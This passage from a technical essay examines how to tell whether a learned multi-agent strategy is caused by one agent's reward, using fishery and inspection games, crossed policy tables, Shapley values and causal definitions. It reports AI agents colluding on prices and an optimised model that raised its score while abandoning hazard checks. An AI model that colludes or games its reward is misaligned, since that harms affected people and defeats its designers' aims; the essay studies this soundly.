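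The cause was overfitting, as each program had learned responses that suited its own training rival too closely. Two pairs could settle on the same high price yet react differently after a price cut. In one pair the researchers examined, play returned to the high price from every starting point, but in another pair with the same high price, it did not return from some of them. When the researchers combined one program from each of these pairs, play could end at several prices, none of which was the one the original pairs had shared.

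Suppose programs $a$ and $b$ collude with each other, as do $c$ and $d$, but $a$ and $d$ do not. Then collusion is a property of a particular pair of policies, not of $a$ or $d$ alone. The exact best-response checks on frozen pricing programs tested whether one member of a pair could earn more by changing its policy. Splitting the pairs instead tested whether the same policy still produced high prices with a different rival, and usually it did not.

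This can mislead a designer who tests finished agents. Suppose she adds a penalty for high prices to firm 1's reward, retrains both firms, and then tests the old and new versions of firm 1 with rivals from other sessions. Both versions may earn competitive profits, so the test shows no difference. The penalty could still have ended collusion between firm 1 and its own rival. The test can't detect that, because even the old version didn't collude with the rivals from other sessions. Before using a fixed population to study a strategy, the designer therefore needs to check that the unchanged agent still uses the strategy with that population.

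A division of labour can also depend on the particular pair. The selfish pairs that Wei and colleagues trained in Cleanup always had one cleaner and one free rider. If a test filled both places by drawing at random from such a pair, with replacement, a quarter of the games would have two free riders and a quarter would have two cleaners. This would change the group's results even though the agents themselves were the same.

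Simpler strategies may transfer better. Eschenbaum and colleagues trained another set of programs whose only input was their own last price. At the higher cost levels, these programs also reached high profits, and they kept them when paired with unfamiliar rivals. Further learning then lowered those profits. However, a program that can't observe its rival's price can't directly punish a price cut, so its high prices may not be collusion in the usual sense.

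Some agents work well with unfamiliar partners even without such restrictions. In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, LeRoy and Kolb (2025) trained teams of observers that spot moving targets and drones that chase them. Each agent learned independently alongside the same teammates. The teams averaged 125 points with their usual members and 129 when an agent trained by a different algorithm replaced one of them. Agents that had trained with a rotating set of partners averaged 175 with the replacement, which was not significantly better than 129. Standard deviations were above 140, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate gain or loss. The results still suggest that dependence on a particular partner varies with the game and needs testing each time.

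### Fixed opponents as a yardstick

After a reward change, an agent may win as often against its co-retrained opponent as it did before, perhaps because neither side has changed or because both have become much better. If it wins more often, it may have improved or its opponent may have become worse.

Researchers who evolve competing programs, by making random changes to copies of a program and keeping the copies that perform best, have faced this problem for decades. Simione and Nolfi (2019) explain in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* why scores against current opponents are a poor measure of progress. They trace the problem's usual name to the biologist Leigh Van Valen, who in 1973 borrowed it from the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, in whose country people must keep running to stay in the same place.

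In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed testing current individuals against ancestral opponents. After a run ends, the experimenter takes the best individuals from each generation and matches them with saved opponents from earlier generations. These opponents no longer change, so the scores of two generations that face the same ones can be compared. In 1998, Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano introduced the master tournament, which adds opponents from later generations.

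Simione and Nolfi evolved simulated robots, with predators selected for catching prey quickly and prey for escaping, and tested them against both current and past opponents. Scores ranged from 0, the best result for the prey, to 1, the best for the predator. After 150,000 generations, the predators scored only about 0.25 against current prey but about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. The prey had improved too, since predators from generation 10,000 scored only about 0.1 against them. Much of this progress did not show up in scores between contemporaries, which had stayed fairly stable.

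These gains came from an algorithm that kept some opponents aside and discarded robots that did well only against the others. With an ordinary algorithm, later robots did no better against old opponents than against recent ones. Agents can keep beating their current rivals by replacing one skill with another. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2004) gives the example of a robot that learns to dodge left, then switches to dodging right when its opponent adapts. If the opponent later changes back, the robot no longer knows how to dodge left.

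Ancestral opponents come from the same history as the agent under test, so the agent may have learned to beat that line of opponents and still lose to others. Simione and Nolfi describe earlier experiments in which robots that evolved against an archive of all past champions did better against the archive than robots that evolved without one, but were less effective overall. Opponents from separate replications (repeats of the experiment with different random seeds) give a more independent test. In a test of a reward intervention, they also give neither the old nor the new version of agent 1 an advantage from familiarity, provided that neither version trained with them.

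In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used programs written by people as the benchmark. In the game Core War, small programs called warriors share a computer's memory and compete to crash one another. The researchers had OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 mini write and modify warriors, and kept the best ones.

The first experiment evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written opponents. For 96.3% of the human warriors, at least one evolved warrior could win or tie, but a single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of them on average. Success against the training opponent did not reliably predict success in general, much as high profits with a training rival did not reliably predict profits with a new one.

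In a second experiment, each new warrior had to beat earlier warriors from its own run. Kumar and colleagues tested the evolved warriors against a fixed set of 317 human-written warriors that were not used in the runs. Over 96 runs, the share of these that an evolved warrior beat or tied rose with successive rounds. Since the human-written warriors stayed the same, the rise must have come from the evolved warriors. Their patterns of wins and losses also became more alike across runs, although their code did not.

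Some warriors still beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. Training new warriors against up to ten predecessors, instead of only the latest one, produced 77% fewer cycles. Where cycles remain, an agent's rank depends on the mix of opponents in the fixed population. Suppose a win scores 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If half the opponents play rock, a quarter play paper and a quarter play scissors, always playing paper earns an average of ¼ point, rock earns 0 and scissors loses ¼. If half play scissors instead, with a quarter each playing rock and paper, rock comes first and paper last. A reward change that switched agent 1 from paper to rock would therefore lower its score against the first population and raise it against the second.

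## Can an effect be divided between the changed agent and its partners?

The baseline run and the co-retrained run each produce a trained agent 1 and a trained set of partners. The experimenter can pair either version of agent 1 with either set of partners, turn off learning, and measure the same outcome in all four combinations.

In the fishery, the baseline agent 1 never fines and the baseline agent 2 always overharvests. At the equilibrium under the new reward, agent 1 fines 20% of the time and agent 2 overharvests 50% of the time. Agent 2's average reward per round is $2+y(1-5x)$, where $x$ is the fining rate and $y$ the overharvesting rate, so the four combinations give agent 2 these rewards:

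| | Agent 2 from the baseline run | Agent 2 from the changed run |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 from the baseline run | 3 | 2.5 |
| Agent 1 from the changed run | 2 | 2 |

Let $B(\pi,p)$ be the outcome when agent 1 has policy $\pi$ and its partners have policies $p$. Replacing only agent 1, or only its partner, gives two differences from the baseline:

$$A=B(\pi_{\text{new}},p_{\text{old}})-B(\pi_{\text{old}},p_{\text{old}})=2-3=-1,$$

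$$P=B(\pi_{\text{old}},p_{\text{new}})-B(\pi_{\text{old}},p_{\text{old}})=2.5-3=-0.5.$$

These add up to −1.5, but agent 2's reward fell by only 1 point between the two runs. The missing half point is the interaction, which measures how far the effect of replacing one side depends on which version of the other side is present:

$$I=B(\pi_{\text{new}},p_{\text{new}})-B(\pi_{\text{new}},p_{\text{old}})-B(\pi_{\text{old}},p_{\text{new}})+B(\pi_{\text{old}},p_{\text{old}})=0.5.$$

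The total is always $A+P+I$. The interaction is positive here because agent 2 loses reward to fines only when it overharvests. If it overharvests half as often, it loses half as much at the same rate of fining.

The designer changed only agent 1's reward, so that change caused the whole fall of 1 point, including $P$. The table shows only which finished policies account for the fall. If the outcome is the overharvesting rate, both rows contain 100% and 50%, so the entire fall comes from the change in agent 2's policy, even though agent 2 would not have changed its policy without agent 1's new reward.

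### Swapping finished policies and retraining agent 1

The crossed table can also be filled in by training. Instead of moving a finished agent 1 between partners, the experimenter trains a new agent 1 with each reward against each frozen set of partners. For the fishery, this changes one entry a great deal:

| | Frozen agent 2 from the baseline run | Agent 2 from the changed run |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 trained with the old reward | 3 | 2.5 |
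| Agent 1 trained with the new reward | −2 | 2 (from the run where both learned) |

The finished agent 1 still fines only 20% of the time when paired with the old partner. But an agent 1 that trains against that partner fines every time, which lowers agent 2's reward to −2. With retraining, $A$ is −5, $P$ is −0.5 and $I$ is +4.5, so the total is still −1.

A company planning to release an updated agent among partners that have not been updated needs the swapped table, provided that no agent keeps learning. A researcher who wants to know what the new reward teaches agent 1 when its partners stay unchanged needs the retrained table.

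Swapping has another weakness, which is that policies from different runs may work badly together even if no reward has changed, as the pricing programs did when Eschenbaum and colleagues paired them across training sessions. Suppose a new reward has no effect and both runs end with a collusion index of 0.8, but the two mixed pairs score 0. Then $A$ and $P$ are both −0.8 and $I$ is +1.6. The table appears to show two large effects cancelled by an even larger interaction, but two baseline runs with different random seeds could produce the same table. An experimenter who swaps policies therefore needs a second table made entirely from baseline runs, to measure how much disruption comes from pairing policies that were not trained together.

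### Separate training, joint training and exchanged roles

Language models can depend heavily on having trained together. In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two agents based on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to plan a path across a 10-by-10 grid. One agent uses tools to find a route, and the other checks the result and gives the final moves. A single untrained model solved 5% of the tasks. When the researchers trained the two roles separately, the agents solved 11% and 14.5% on their own and 16% as a pair. Agents that trained together solved 96%, but when the researchers swapped their policies, the score fell to 6%.

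Zhao and colleagues used the same reward functions for each role in the single-agent and multi-agent settings, so the gap between 16% and 96% shows how much joint training can matter even with rewards unchanged. But joint training may have taught each agent both how to work with partners in general and how to work with this particular one. Pairing a tool agent from one joint run with a planning agent from another would help to separate these effects, but the ablation (a test that removes or alters one component at a time) did not include such a pair.

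The 6% result came from a test in which the researchers gave each agent the other's role, according to the project's software documentation (PettingLLMs, *Ablation Studies*). Both policies came from the same joint run, and each was doing a job it had not learned, so the result is not an entry in a crossed table. The collapse shows that the agents had specialised in their roles, but either might still work well with an unfamiliar partner if it kept its own role.

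The documentation also reports that the pair solved 68% of tasks when each agent learned only from the reward for its own role, 89% when both learned only from the team's result, and 96% with a mixture. These runs changed both agents' rewards together, so they can't show what either change did alone. The documentation describes the mixture as 70% team reward and 30% individual reward, but the paper adds the two with equal weight, so the details need checking.

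### Dividing the interaction

The division depends on which side the experimenter changes first. In the retrained fishery table, agent 2's average goes from 3 to 2 in either order. If agent 1's reward changes first, the average falls to −2 and then rises to 2 when the adapted partner is brought in, so agent 1's share is −5 and the partner's is +4. If the adapted partner comes first, the average falls to 2.5 and then to 2, so each share is −0.5.

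The frozen-partner and adaptation effects correspond to changing agent 1 first. This order makes practical sense because agent 2 adapts only because agent 1 has changed. The other order starts by pairing the adapted agent 2 with the unchanged agent 1, which the reward change would not produce by itself. That pairing is still needed to find out how the adapted partner would affect the old agent 1.

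A common compromise is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley, one of the originators of the Markov game, proposed in 1953. It averages each part's contribution over all possible orders. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ parts, and let $v(S)$ be the outcome when the parts in $S$ are in their new version and the rest in their old one. Part $i$ receives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

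The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before $i$. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) lists the properties that make this way of dividing the total attractive: the shares add up to the total, parts that play equal roles get equal shares, and a part that never makes a difference gets nothing.

Splitting the effect in two assigns $A+I/2$ to agent 1 and $P+I/2$ to its partners. In the retrained fishery table, that is −2.75 for agent 1 and +1.75 for agent 2. The +1.75 is the average of two effects with opposite signs. The adapted partner earns 0.5 less than the old one beside an agent 1 trained with the old reward, and 4 more beside one trained with the new reward.

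Equal shares can also hide very different causes. Here are three invented cases in which a strategy appears 0% of the time at first and 100% of the time after both sides have changed:

| Case | Only agent 1 changed | Only partners changed | Both changed | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each change adds half | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50 and 50 |
| Both changes are necessary | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50 and 50 |
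| Either change is enough | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50 and 50 |

A designer who wants to remove the strategy can reverse either change if both are necessary, but has to reverse both if either is enough. The four original entries show which case applies, so there is little reason to publish the averages without them.

### When an entry has no single value

In the retrained fishery table, the bottom-right entry of 2 comes from the run where both agents were learning. Retraining agent 1 against a frozen copy of the adapted partner might not reproduce that entry, since every fining rate would give agent 1 the same reward.

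Agent 2's reward does depend on the fining rate. With $y$ at 50%, it is $2.5-2.5x$, which ranges from 2.5 if agent 1 never fines to 0 if it always does. The interaction then ranges from +5 down to +2.5. A learning algorithm will return a number in that range that depends on where agent 1 started and on details of training. If fining gave agent 1 even slightly less reward, its fining rate would go to 0%, and if it gave slightly more, the rate would go to 100%.

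More repetitions would not fix this problem. It will recur in any game where the agents settle on a random mixture of actions, because an agent has a reason to keep randomising at equilibrium only if the actions it mixes earn the same. The experimenter can check for it by testing several fixed fining rates against the frozen partner. If agent 1 earns about the same with all of them but the outcome varies, she should report the range of outcomes.

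### Releasing the partners one at a time

The crossed table groups all of agent 1's partners together. In Harvest, where Hughes and colleagues gave one of five agents an envy penalty, that group contains four learners. An experimenter could find out which of them contribute to the effect by letting them learn in stages.

At each stage, agent 1 and a chosen set $F$ of partners train from scratch, while the other partners stay frozen at their baseline policies. The experimenter does this once with the old reward and once with the new one, and calls the difference in the outcome $D(F)$. With no partners learning, $D(\varnothing)$ is the frozen-partner effect. With all of them learning, $D(F)$ is the total effect. If she releases partners 2, 3, 4 and 5 in that order, the adaptation effect is the sum of four steps:

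$$D(\{2,3,4,5\})-D(\varnothing)=\bigl[D(\{2\})-D(\varnothing)\bigr]+\bigl[D(\{2,3\})-D(\{2\})\bigr]+\cdots$$

The runs with the old reward serve as the control copy at every stage, because an untrained partner placed among three experienced ones might behave strangely regardless of agent 1's reward.

The credit each partner gets also depends on the order in which they are released to learn. Suppose the apples last only if at least three of the four partners learn to pick less, and that each partner does so when it can learn. Releasing the first two then changes nothing, releasing the third produces the whole improvement, and releasing the fourth adds nothing. If the experimenter reverses the order, a different partner gets the credit. The Shapley average would give each partner a quarter of the credit, which is fair but doesn't show that three are enough.

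If the partners are interchangeable, only the number that are learning matters, so five stages cover every case. If each partner has its own role, there are 16 possible sets of learning partners, but an experimenter who suspects one partner can start by unfreezing only that partner.

She could also start the released partners from their baseline policies instead of from scratch, but the last stage would then test whether the old behaviour is stable and would no longer match the co-retrained run.

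### Replaying the partners' training

To keep agent 1 from meeting experts at its first step, an experimenter can save the partners at every update of the baseline run. A new agent 1 with the new reward then trains at each update $k$ against the partners saved at update $k$ of that run. The partners improve just as they did in the baseline run, regardless of what the new agent 1 does.

If agent 1 keeps its old reward and starts with the same parameters and random numbers, the replay reproduces the baseline run. With the new reward, any difference in agent 1 therefore comes from its own learning, with no response from its partners' learning. The simple learners in the fishery, with both rates starting at 50% and a step size of 0.1, give these fining rates:

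| Updates | Baseline run | New reward, replayed partner | New reward, both learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 42% | 41% |
| 8 | 0% | 21% | 0% |
| 20 | 0% | 100% | 44% |

Agent 2's adaptation lowered agent 1's fining rate by only 1 point after three updates, but by 56 points after 20. Replay can be used to measure how the effect divides between the agents throughout training, instead of only at the end.

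Psychologists have long used a similar arrangement, the yoked control, in which one subject's behaviour determines what happens to both members of a pair. *A Translational Paradigm to Study the Effects of Uncontrollable Stress in Humans* describes a design that Seligman and Maier developed in the 1960s to study learned helplessness. One group of animals could escape electric shocks. Each animal in a second group received the same number, duration and pattern of shocks as its partner in the first but could not control them, and a third group received no shocks. Comparing the two shocked groups was supposed to separate the effect of control from the effect of the shocks.

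Critics have pointed out that ordinary variation between subjects can produce such a difference even if control has no effect. Suppose half the animals learn a response after one shock and the other half after five, regardless of whether they control the shocks. An animal in control receives shocks until it learns, so all animals in control learn. A yoked animal that needs five shocks gets only one if its partner was a quick learner. With random pairing, this happens in a quarter of pairs, so only 75% of the yoked animals learn. Randomisation does not remove the 25-point gap, because the treatment always fits the animal in control better than its partner. Some critics consider the flaw impossible to repair, although others have defended the design.

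Teaching experiments have the same problem of fit. *Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement* describes giving one learner help that adapts to their needs and giving a second learner exactly the same help. The second learner may also need that help, in which case it is tailored to both.

Recorded partners also adapted to the original agent 1. They may have become harder to beat as it became stronger, which would make them unusually good training for that agent and less good for any other. A copy with the old reward but a different random seed might do worse against the recording than the original did. The experimenter should therefore train several copies with each reward against the same recording, all with new seeds. Every copy then learns from partners that adapted to a different agent, so the comparison between rewards avoids the usual yoked-control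 bias. Comparing agents trained against the recording directly with agents whose partners were responding to them can bring the bias back.

Published tests that change one agent's reward and replay its partners' checkpoints are hard to find, though some may exist. The closest test is a single-agent experiment. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) trained pairs of agents on Atari video games. An active agent learned by playing, while a passive agent with different starting parameters learned from the same data in the same order. The passive agents generally failed to learn well. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of the situations the active agent met, on average across 57 games.

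Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to actions that the active agent rarely tried. The passive network's estimates of their value were wrong, and it could not correct them by trying the actions itself. In another experiment, they copied a partly trained agent, froze the original and trained the copy on data from the original's play. The copy's performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) uses the tandem arrangement for agents that learn a model of their environment.

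Unlike these passive learners, an agent that trains with replayed partners chooses its own actions and sees their results, so it can discover that it has overestimated an action. Only the partners' learning comes from the recording. The Atari results are therefore weak evidence that a replay would fail, but they do show that experience generated around one learner can be poor training for another.

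### Scoring agents after training

Several recent methods divide a group's result among its members without retraining any agents. One of them, *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025), combines a causal model of the agents' interaction with Shapley values. It estimates how the group's outcome would change if an agent acted differently, and uses a separate synergy index to measure how much the group achieves beyond its members' individual contributions. It took an average of 0.79 seconds per dataset on ordinary processors.

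Yang and colleagues propose something similar for teams of language models. They would replay a conversation up to the first turn of the agent they want to remove, replace that agent with a fixed baseline such as silence, and let the others continue. They report no experimental results.

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid reruns by tracing which messages the final answer drew on. In one of their examples, agent B supplies the key evidence and agent E writes the answer from it, while three others add background, a rewording and a summary that the answer doesn't need. B and E each get half the credit. On a medical question-answering task with three agents, the method needed 85.7% fewer model calls than a full Shapley calculation and ranked the agents broadly similarly (rank correlation 0.81). The researchers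 also found cases where an agent contributed little content but its failure would do a lot of damage.

All these scores measure what agents contribute once their policies exist. Suppose an analyst takes the fishery agents at equilibrium under the new reward and stops agent 1 from fining for a round. Agent 2 can't see the difference and has a fixed policy, so it still overharvests 50% of the time. Agent 1's run-time contribution to the overharvesting rate is therefore zero. But agent 1's new reward caused the rate to fall from 100% to 50%, because agent 2 learned its policy while agent 1 was fining it. To discover this, the analyst would have to retrain both agents with agent 1's old reward.

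## When does a strategy count as caused by one agent's reward?

Someone who says that agent 1's reward caused a strategy could mean any of three things:

- Replacing the reward with a particular other one makes the strategy disappear.
- An agent with this reward learns the strategy whatever its partners do.
- The designer wrote the wrong reward.

Whether replacing a reward removes the strategy depends on the replacement. A large penalty for firing might end the shooting in Gathering when a small one wouldn't. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) includes the replacement value in its definition of causation, in which one value rather than another causes one outcome rather than another. The co-retrained design tests whether the strategy disappears when the group keeps learning, while the frozen-partner design tests whether it disappears when the agent's partners don't learn.

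To test the claim that the reward produces the strategy whatever the partners do, an experimenter can train new agents with the original reward in many fixed populations. If the strategy fails to appear in one of them, the claim is false. Testing more populations can't prove the claim, because an untested one might be an exception, but in a small game a calculation can prove it. Before any intervention in the fishery, agent 1 lost a point for every fine it imposed, so never fining was its best response to any partner. Agent 2's overharvesting, however, was a best response only to a partner that fined less than 20% of the time.

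Whether the reward is wrong depends on what the designer wanted, which training runs can't show. Sometimes reading the reward function is enough to find a mismatch. If the designer wanted restraint, a function that gives agent 2 more reward for unpunished overharvesting than for restraint conflicts with that aim. Training runs can still show whether the agent's behaviour earns it a high return. If an agent keeps doing something that earns it a low return, the problem is probably in how it learned.

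A reward change can remove a strategy even if the original reward was right. The bonus for fining overharvesters halved overharvesting, but agent 1 had never overharvested, and its original reward may have correctly accounted for what it loses by issuing a fine. The bonus compensated for a problem in agent 2's reward. A drastic enough replacement reward will remove almost any strategy. If the designer rewarded agent 1 in Gathering only for standing in a corner, it would stop shooting, but that wouldn't mean one point per apple was a mistake.

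### A second change in the fishery

Suppose agent 1 keeps its bonus and the agents are at the equilibrium with 20% fining and 50% overharvesting. The designer raises agent 2's payoff for restraint from 2 to 2.5, hoping to reduce overharvesting.

If she freezes agent 1 at 20% fining, overharvesting earns agent 2 an average of 2 per round and restraint earns 2.5, so agent 2 stops overharvesting altogether. (The starting figure of 50% comes from the run where both agents learned, since a control copy with the old payoff would be indifferent.)

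If agent 1 can learn too, the only equilibrium is again one where both agents randomise. With $x$ as the fining rate and $y$ as the overharvesting rate, the conditions that leave each agent indifferent are now:

$$3-5x=2.5\;\Rightarrow\;x=10\%,\qquad 2y-1=0\;\Rightarrow\;y=50\%.$$

As before, each agent's rate depends only on the other's payoffs.

| Outcome | Before the change | Agent 1 frozen | Both adapt |
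|---|---|---|---|
| Overharvesting rate | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Fining rate | 20% | 20% | 10% |

Changing agent 2's reward affects only agent 1's behaviour, but a reward can be wrong even if changing it doesn't remove the strategy. Agent 2's reward is higher for unpunished overharvesting than for restraint, which conflicts with what the designer wants. If she had run only the co-retrained comparison, she could easily conclude that this reward has nothing to do with overharvesting.

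She could reduce equilibrium overharvesting to 25% by changing agent 1's reward again, this time raising its bonus for a correct fine from 1 to 3. A bigger change to agent 2's reward would also work. If its reward for restraint were more than 3, agent 2 would never overharvest, whatever agent 1 did, and agent 1 would stop fining.

### Penalties and crime

*The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) describes the same effect in a game between drivers and the police. Drivers prefer to speed when no police are around and to obey the limit when they are. The police prefer to enforce the law when drivers are speeding and not to enforce it when they aren't. As in the fishery, both sides randomise in the only equilibrium. If the fine for speeding goes up, drivers speed as often as before and the police enforce the law less. The same happens if obeying the law becomes more attractive,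 which corresponds to the higher payoff for restraint in the fishery.

Tsebelis calls the common mistake of treating other agents as part of nature the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who at first had only nature to deal with. A person deciding whether to take an umbrella can treat the chance of rain as fixed, but a driver deciding whether to speed can't treat policing that way, because the police respond to how much people speed. Freezing a partner makes it more like the rain, because it stops adapting to what the other agent learns.

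He accepts that a higher penalty may well reduce speeding in the short run, before the police respond. For a lasting reduction, he recommends changing the payoffs of whoever monitors the behavior. He extends the argument to regulated industries, economic sanctions and managers who supervise staff. In each case, he expects harsher penalties or better rewards to reduce monitoring and leave the level of misconduct unchanged.

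### Do real learners behave this way?

Tsebelis argues that the players needn't be highly rational, because people who switch to whatever has been working better reach the same equilibrium. Other political theorists disputed how far the result extends. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) concluded that it holds in some cases but not in others.

The result also depends on the enforcer, agent 1, being unable to commit to a fining rate. If agent 1 permanently fixed its rate at 11%, agent 2 would earn an average of 2.45 points from overharvesting and 2.5 from restraint, so it would always restrain itself. Agent 1 would then lose 0.11 points a round on needless fines, and if it were still learning, it would fine less often.

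The simple learners in the fishery also cycle. If both start at the old equilibrium and learn in very small steps, overharvesting first falls to about 34% under the higher payoff for restraint, then climbs to about 66%. An experimenter who stopped at the first low point would report that the new payoff had worked.

Experiments with people support part of the theory. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people play for money in a laboratory. Half could steal from one another, gaining 5 points per theft. The other half could pay 5 points to inspect someone and received 10 for catching a thief. The fine for a caught thief rose from 6 to 25 points after 15 rounds in one experiment and fell from 25 to 6 in the other. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the round-by-round averages in each experiment.

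| Fine | Theft predicted | Theft observed | Inspection predicted | Inspection observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 50% | 54–66% and 64–72% | 83% | 48–56% and 54–64% |
| 25 points | 50% | 33–46% and 44–52% | 20% | 31–40% and 42–56% |

When the fine for theft rose, inspectors cut back much less than the equilibrium predicts. Theft also fell, although the equilibrium predicts no change. In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) instead raised the inspectors' reward, in an experiment with 200 people. Theft fell, as predicted, but inspections rose when they were predicted to stay the same. In both studies, changing one side's payoffs changed how both sides behaved.

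Part of the explanation may be that people adjust slowly, which Rauhut (*Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, 2009) found by fitting a learning model to such decisions. Enforcers may also hold back for reasons outside the theory. Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel (*The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence*, 2014) found that people acting as judges were less likely to punish when fines were high and the evidence was uncertain. These judges worried far more about punishing someone wrongly than about letting an offender go.

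Rauhut and Junker also simulated learners that remembered every past round and responded to the average. Theft and inspection oscillated, but their average rates came close to the equilibrium. When the researchers added random noise to the learners' decisions, higher fines began to deter theft. Decisions that were about half noise and half calculation matched the human results well, although the researchers acknowledge that the simulation results depend on the kind of noise they chose.

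Learning programs also often keep some randomness so that they keep exploring. Suppose that each agent in the fishery picks an option that pays $d$ more per round $e^d$ times as often as the other. When the payoff for restraint rises from 2 to 2.5, overharvesting falls from 28% to 21% and fining from 39% to 36%. If agent 1 had been frozen at 39%, overharvesting would have fallen to 19%, so agent 1's adaptation cancels only about a quarter of the effect. The complete cancellation that Tsebelis describes therefore requires agents that respond sharply to small differences in reward, and experimenters have to measure how sharply their own agents respond.

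### When two rewards share the responsibility

Two agents pick apples from a shared patch, each earning a point per apple, and by the end of every baseline run the patch is bare. The designer has a replacement reward with a penalty for picking the last few apples. To find out whose reward is responsible, she can co-train four sets of populations: one with the original rewards, one with only agent 1's reward changed, one with only agent 2's changed, and one with both changed. Here are four possible results, given as the share of runs in which the agents strip the patch:

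| Cause of the stripping | Original rewards | Only agent 1 changed | Only agent 2 changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's reward alone | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Both rewards are necessary | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Either reward is sufficient | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Neither change matters | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

This differs from crossing finished policies, because here the designer changes the rewards and every agent learns from scratch. If she had changed the rewards only one at a time, she couldn't have distinguished the last two rows, and she might have concluded that neither reward was responsible when either one was enough to ruin the patch.

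Lawyers use the but-for test, under which A causes B if B would not have happened without A. Each reward passes this test when the strategy requires both. But if either reward alone is enough to produce the strategy, neither passes, even though the agents would not have stripped the patch if both rewards had been different.

The test also fails when a backup cause would have produced the same outcome. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Her throw clearly caused the break, even though the bottle would have broken without it. Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition in 2001 to handle such cases, and the 2015 paper simplifies it. Under this definition, an event is a cause if the outcome would disappear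 when the event is changed and some other facts are held as they actually were. Billy's rock did not in fact hit the bottle. If that fact is held fixed and Suzy's throw is removed, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw counts as a cause.

The frozen-partner design follows the same reasoning. Suppose agent 1 strips the patch so quickly that agent 2 learns to look for food elsewhere. If the designer changes agent 1's reward and retrains both, agent 2 learns to strip the patch instead, and agent 1's reward fails the but-for test. If she freezes agent 2, it goes on looking elsewhere and the patch survives. In Halpern's notation, with $r_1'$ as the new reward and $p_2$ as the policy that agent 2 actually had,

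$$[\,r_1\leftarrow r_1',\;p_2\leftarrow p_2^{\text{actual}}\,]\;\neg\,\text{stripped}.$$

Agent 1's reward was therefore a cause of what happened in the baseline run, even though changing it would not have saved the patch. Halpern's definition concerns particular events and assumes a model without feedback loops. To apply it to a training run, the designer has to treat each update as a separate step, so replaying agent 2's whole series of policies fits the definition better than freezing its final policy.

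When either reward alone is sufficient for the strategy, the pair of rewards is the cause under the 2015 definition, and each reward is only part of it. Each reward would be a cause under the earlier versions. It would also be a cause under other definitions that *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) summarises, which count something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the outcome.

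One reward change can also determine whether another has any effect. If the designer of the fishery had raised the payoff for restraint before giving agent 1 its bonus, behavior would not have changed, because agent 1 would still never have fined and overharvesting would still have had a higher payoff (3) than restraint (2.5). After the bonus, the same change halves the fining rate.

### When the training was too narrow

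An agent can learn a bad strategy from a good reward if its training partners are too similar. Suppose agent 1, with its bonus for fining overharvesters, trains only with partners that always overharvest. It learns to fine every time. When the designer then moves it to a fishery where only one partner in ten overharvests, it still fines everyone and loses an average of 0.8 points a round. It would lose nothing if it never fined.

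Removing the bonus and retraining would stop these fines. But the reward already penalised them, and agent 1 had never trained with a restrained partner. To test this explanation, the designer can keep the reward and train agent 1 with a wider range of partners. If the strategy disappears, the reward alone was not enough to produce it.

In other cases it is harder to tell what was at fault. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained pairs of small language models to make soup in the simulated kitchen of the game Overcooked. Both cooks received the same reward, based on the number of soups the pair delivered. In a layout where each cook could reach everything needed for a soup, training raised deliveries from 0.2 to 6.8 per episode, but one cook did most of the work while the other chose to wait 72% of the time. They never passed each other anything.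 When each cook worked alone, one delivered 4 soups and the other 2.

In a second layout, neither cook could make soup alone, because one side had the ingredients and the other had the pots. With the same reward and training method, the pair delivered 7.6 soups by passing ingredients over a counter, and neither cook delivered any alone.

The reward therefore doesn't produce idling in every kitchen. It was adequate for a designer who only wanted soup. If she also wanted the cooks to share the work, she couldn't tell from a high score whether they did, because the reward didn't include it.

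The study doesn't establish that too little variety in training partners caused the idling, because the researchers varied the kitchen but gave each cook only one partner. A cook whose partner already does everything has little reason to help. Training the idle cook with the same reward but many partners, including slow and inactive ones, would show whether the lack of variety caused the idling. The idle cook may also have been more useful than it looked, since the pair delivered more soups than either cook did alone. Mao and Perrault checked who did which job in only one training run.

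The range of training situations can matter as much as the range of partners. In Malenfant's moral-hazard game, a model can pay to uncover a hazard that threatens another agent. After an automatic method rewrote the instructions of one model, Muse Spark 1.1, to improve its score, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the model's rate of investigation fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the training cases, the hazardous option was always the one with the highest visible value, so the agents could avoid it without investigating. When Malenfant kept the new instructions but changed where the hazard was, success fell to 12.5% and then to 0%.

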